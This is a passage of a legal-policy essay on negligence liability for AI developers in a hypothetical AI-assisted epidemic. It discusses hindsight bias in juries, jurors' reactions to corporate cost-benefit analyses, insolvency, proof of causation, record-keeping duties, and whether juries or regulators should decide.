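In the worked example, the filter passed the risk-utility test as long as the yearly probability of an epidemic was above 0.029 percent. A jury would have to estimate that probability after an epidemic had happened, which makes it more likely to put the figure too high. The developer would have to estimate it before release, knowing that a plaintiff could later use its documents against it, so it has reasons to put the figure too low or not to write it down at all.

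### Judging a precaution after the flood

In negligence cases, courts must judge whether a precaution was worthwhile given what the defendant should have known at the time. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can judge this once they know what happened. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay $100,000 each winter for an operator who would raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cause $1 million in damage, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10 percent.

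Some students heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before any flood, and 24 percent of them voted to hire the operator. Others heard nearly the same evidence as a trial, after a barge and ice had lodged under the bridge and flooded a bakery. The judge told them to use only the information available at the time, but 57.7 percent found the city negligent for not hiring the operator. In another version of the trial, the judge also asked students to imagine how events could have turned out differently, but 56 percent still found the city negligent.

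The students at the planning hearing probably had the better answer. A witness testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the past 60 years, or about 8 percent, and a flood also required something to block the bridge. But the experiment was small, the participants did not deliberate, and a trial, unlike a hearing, invites people to assign blame. Kamin and Rachlinski also acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that have not happened yet, and developers can be expected to make this mistake.

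Later work supports the main result. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. In one story, a strawberry farmer spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers. People who read that a flood then killed a worker and his two children thought the flood had been more likely, and the farmer more negligent, than people who read that the river stayed low. When participants saw both endings of a similar story about a speeding driver side by side, 90 percent rated the driver equally negligent in each. Most people therefore seem to regard the outcome's influence on their judgment as a mistake when they notice it.

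Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarizes a 2016 study by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan that found the same hindsight bias in judges' negligence decisions. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks replications, lists one successful and two failed replications of the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's original 1975 experiment on hindsight, but the studies closest to a negligence trial have held up better.

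The most promising remedy is an expert's estimate. When Kneer and Skoczeń added a witness who put the chance of a flood at 5 percent, the outcome no longer had a statistically significant effect on judgments of probability or negligence, though it still affected blame and punishment. This remedy would be harder to use in the epidemic case because there is no equivalent of river records, and each side could find a forecaster whose estimate suited it. An estimate the developer recorded before release, when nobody knew the outcome, would be more useful than one prepared for trial.

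Jurors can reasonably raise their estimate of the risk after an epidemic. Suppose they had thought a yearly probability of 0.01 percent and one of 1 percent equally likely to be right. An epidemic in the first year should make them about 99 percent confident in the higher figure, which raises their average estimate from 0.505 percent to about 0.99 percent. The new estimate is sound, but it is not evidence of what the developer should have known. The jury should set it aside under ordinary negligence rules, whereas *Barker* lets a California jury judge a design in hindsight.

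### Jurors who punish the calculation

Experiments by the economist W. Kip Viscusi suggest that a developer could hurt its defense by showing the jury a careful risk-utility analysis. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) reviews two studies of almost 700 people eligible for jury service. They read about a car company that had decided not to spend $40 million on a safer electrical system, which would have prevented ten expected deaths at $4 million per life. Participants then chose whether to award punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victims.

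| What the company had done | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, the compensation courts had awarded | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that played no part in the decision | 89% | $3 million |
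| Analysis, with an account of how similar studies had led to safer cars | 76% | $1 million |

The company that placed the highest value on lives faced the largest award. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated that value as a number they had to exceed to change the company's behavior. Explaining the purpose of the analysis only brought the median award back to what it was when there was no analysis.

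However, the jurors may have been right to find fault. Viscusi reports elsewhere in the article that economists estimated the value of a statistical life at around $7 million in 2000, and at that value the company should have made the change. This does not excuse a larger penalty for a better analysis, but it makes the experiments stronger evidence that jurors set the amount badly than that they punish blameless companies. Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* criticizes a related argument by Viscusi and Reid Hastie that hindsight makes juries poor at setting punitive damages.

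MacCoun replied in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that Viscusi's result should surprise nobody after the Ford Pinto controversy. MacCoun repeats the popular story that Ford used a cost-benefit analysis to reject an $11 change that would have protected the car's fuel system. In 1972 a Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind. The fire killed the driver and badly injured 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, later reduced to $3.5 million.

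Drawing on the legal scholar Gary Schwartz's article *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*, Viscusi explains that the famous memorandum concerned fires after rollovers, not the rear-end collisions at issue in the case, and that Ford prepared it because it expected a federal safety regulation. In it, Ford estimated the cost of a design change at $137.5 million and the benefit at $49.6 million. The plaintiffs still used the memorandum to portray Ford as indifferent to life.

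The memorandum was a poor analysis even of rollovers. It valued each burn death at $200,000, close to what a court would award for lost income and far below what people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying. Valuing deaths and injuries about three times as highly would have reversed the result. A 1973 General Motors memorandum used the same $200,000 and valued the prevention of fuel fires at $2.20 per new car. Plaintiffs later argued that moving the tank would have cost $8.59. Viscusi calculated that the benefit was about $77 per car at $7 million per life, so a sound analysis would have supported moving the tank.

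Companies may have responded to such cases by writing less down. The faulty ignition switches that GM recalled in 2014 caused 13 documented deaths, yet GM's 315-page investigation report mentions no safety study of the switch or of anything else. The company had told its officials to avoid words such as "defect." Viscusi attributes the apparent lack of studies to the earlier verdicts, which is plausible, though carelessness could also explain it.

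His remedy is a safe harbor for analyses that follow federal procedures and use the Transportation Department's value of life. A company could show the jury an analysis that found that a safety feature was not worth its cost, but the plaintiff could not introduce the analysis separately. A company that left out a feature its own analysis supported would get no protection.

For AI, the easiest number to manipulate would be the probability of harm, which has no official value. In the worked example, a developer could make the filter fail the risk-utility test just by writing 0.01 percent instead of 0.1 percent. A safe harbor for AI developers should therefore require a range of probabilities and an outside review of that range.

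### Reasons not to investigate

Even with fair-minded jurors, liability can give developers a reason not to test for dangers. Ramakrishnan points out that a test showing a model can help with a pathogen may later help a plaintiff prove causation. It may also show that the developer knew of the risk, which could expose it to punitive damages. A developer that never runs the test avoids creating this evidence. The same problem arises in lawsuits over toxic chemicals, but Ramakrishnan considers it worse for AI because regulators do less to force testing and much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies.

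Testing also helps the defense. In *Raine*, OpenAI answered the complaint by citing its mental-health tests and published safety results. Developers therefore have the most reason to avoid tests that might reveal something new and alarming, and less reason to avoid standard tests that a model will probably pass. A developer might test single questions thoroughly but avoid finding out what happens over a month of coaching.

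Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add damages against a developer that loses a lawsuit if it had not looked for the harm and disclosed it, or had not hired independent investigators. Officers and directors who had not hired such investigators could be personally liable after a catastrophe. These penalties would make it expensive for a developer not to know about harms, but only if someone sues it successfully. He doubts that any change to liability would be enough.

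### Harm larger than the company

A developer can lose no more than it owns. In Ramakrishnan's example, a catastrophe would do $200 billion in damage, and a developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three levels of safety measures. The table extends his example by adding the expected damage to the cost of the measures, both for society and for a developer that must pay for any catastrophe until its money runs out.

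| Safety measures | Their cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total expected cost to society | Total expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive measures are best for society, but the developer does best with the basic ones. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives than strict liability here, because a careful developer can avoid liability altogether. That is right, but on his numbers it may achieve little. If courts required the comprehensive measures, the developer would still choose the basic ones, because it would face an expected cost of $60 million instead of spending $200 million to avoid liability. If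 courts required only the advanced measures, it would adopt them for $50 million, so a stricter standard could produce less safety.

Insurance could help by putting more money at stake. If about $40 billion in assets and coverage were available to victims, the comprehensive measures would be cheapest even for a strictly liable developer, provided its premium reflected the measures it took. But insurers usually set premiums from past losses, and there is no record of losses from AI-assisted epidemics. If insurers charged every developer the same premium, insurance would weaken the incentive to take care.

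Punitive damages add nothing once compensation has bankrupted the company. They could do more after a smaller accident with the same cause, while the developer can still pay, but the evidence that they deter is weak. Viscusi's *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations in Environmental and Safety Torts* compared states with and without them on measures such as accident rates and chemical spills, and found no significant effect. *Punitive Damages* (Viscusi 2002) found that mock jurors would not or could not follow instructions designed to produce efficient awards, so a formula set by a legislature seems more likely to work.

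Between a catastrophe and the judgment, a developer that expects to go bankrupt has little more to lose, so it may take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan worries that it would race even faster to build more powerful AI.

### Proving that the safeguard would have helped

The family in the epidemic case must show that the filter would probably have prevented this epidemic, not just that the filter was missing and an epidemic occurred. In the earlier example of a lone attacker, the chance of success was 6 percent with the unguarded model and 2 percent with other tools. The filter removed 60 percent of that difference, which lowered the chance to 3.6 percent. It would therefore have stopped only four of every ten attackers who succeeded with the unguarded model.

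That filter would prevent 2,400 deaths a year on average, but no victim's family could show that it would probably have saved their relative. A developer that expected to win every such case on causation would have no financial reason to install the filter.

Courts have often relaxed the rule when it would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. Ramakrishnan describes a 1962 case in which a ship's captain did not search for a crewman who had fallen overboard and whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. The court awarded full damages, even though a search might well have failed. Under *Zuchowicz*, which allows an inference of causation from the increased risk, the family could reach the jury despite the 40 percent figure.

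If courts applied the rule every time, however, the developer would pay for all ten epidemics when the filter would have stopped four. Awarding 40 percent of the damages would fit the developer's fault better. Some courts already do something similar when a doctor's negligence deprives a patient of a chance of recovery.

*Zuchowicz* would not help a family that can't show which model the attacker used. A developer that hosts its model can log every request, but it gets no logs when other people run published weights on their own machines. Unless investigators recover the attacker's computer, the family may never connect the attack to a particular developer.

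Ramakrishnan observes that this rewards the riskier release. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hosted model causes $100 million in expected harm a year and victims can trace 90% of it to the developer. Publishing the weights would raise the harm to $300 million, but victims could trace only 10%. The developer's expected liability would fall from $90 million to $30 million. He thinks negligence law offsets this somewhat, because choosing the riskier release without good reason is evidence of carelessness. But even a careless developer pays nothing for harm that nobody can trace to it.

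Larger awards could correct for this in principle. If victims can trace only one case in ten, damages would have to be ten times the harm to give the right incentive. That might work for thefts and break-ins, but not for an epidemic, where ordinary damages would already bankrupt the developer.

### Six years of records

The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, which would cover most general-purpose models capable of serious harm, includes a partial remedy. Developers would have to keep records for at least six years after deploying or releasing a model. The records would include test results, logs of the model's behavior, incident reports, and any decision to release the model despite known risks. If a developer failed to produce them, the court could assume that the missing records would have hurt the developer's case (an "adverse inference").

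This duty would make it harder for developers to benefit from ignorance. If a developer avoided testing for biological misuse, it would have no results to produce, and a court could infer that its testing was inadequate. The duty would also help outsiders who can't otherwise learn whether a filter was running.

The inference has three important gaps. It is optional, so a developer could not be sure that destroying records would hurt its case. It applies only to the bill's factors for deciding whether a model is defective, so the family must still prove causation in the usual way. And it does little about published weights, because a developer can't log what happens on other people's computers.

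The six-year period could also end too early, since an attacker can use downloaded weights long after their release. It would be better to start the period for a hosted model when the developer withdraws it, and to keep release records for published weights indefinitely. Courts could also be allowed to infer causation when a developer destroyed logs that would have settled the question. Keeping every conversation for six years would intrude heavily on privacy, so it would make sense to limit long retention to conversations flagged by a safety filter.

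The bill does not protect candid analysis from hostile jurors. A developer that must keep everything may do what GM did and teach its staff which words to avoid. The duty to keep records would work better with a version of Viscusi's safe harbor.

### A jury afterward or a regulator in advance

The epidemic case is close to the worst kind for a jury because it combines a low probability with a great loss. Viscusi found in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that mock jurors made especially large errors about such risks. State judges made fewer errors, but replacing jurors with judges would not solve the problems of insolvency or missing logs.

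Jurors also see only some of the people affected. In an escalator case that Viscusi quotes, Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that an injured passenger appears in court "as a person, not a probability," while the people the design protected are invisible. If an unfiltered model contributed to an epidemic, jurors could not ignore the victims, but nobody would call the thousands of biologists whose work the model had helped to testify.

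Like the students at the planning hearing, a regulator deciding before release would not know the outcome. It could require a safeguard without proving that the safeguard would stop a particular attack. The size of the developer's assets would not matter. The regulator could also bind several developers at once, so that none could excuse a missing safeguard by pointing to the others.

A regulator may dismiss a danger that has never happened, or block useful work because the public will blame it for an epidemic but not for a delayed vaccine. It would also need independent experts, who are scarce. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading developers founded and staff many of the groups that test models, and that these groups depend on the developers for access.

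In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now thinks they are emerging and that lawsuits can't be the main protection. He is right about rare catastrophes. Juries are better suited to frequent harms, such as those in the chatbot cases, because a series of similar incidents gives a fairer picture of the risk than one disaster does. Lawsuits also expose company documents, and there is evidence that they have helped start car recalls.

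### What to write down before release

A jury, a judge and a regulator would all decide better with a record that the developer made before anyone knew the outcome. It can be short, but it should contain:

- the alternative safeguards the developer considered, including any that rivals already use, and what each would add to the existing ones
- estimates of the harm averted and the burden, given as ranges with their sources, and the break-even probability for each safeguard
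- objections from employees and outside testers, in their own words, with the developer's replies
- the reasons for the decision and the names of the people who made it
- a date for review, and the events that would bring it forward, such as a new jailbreak or a rival's release of an equally capable model
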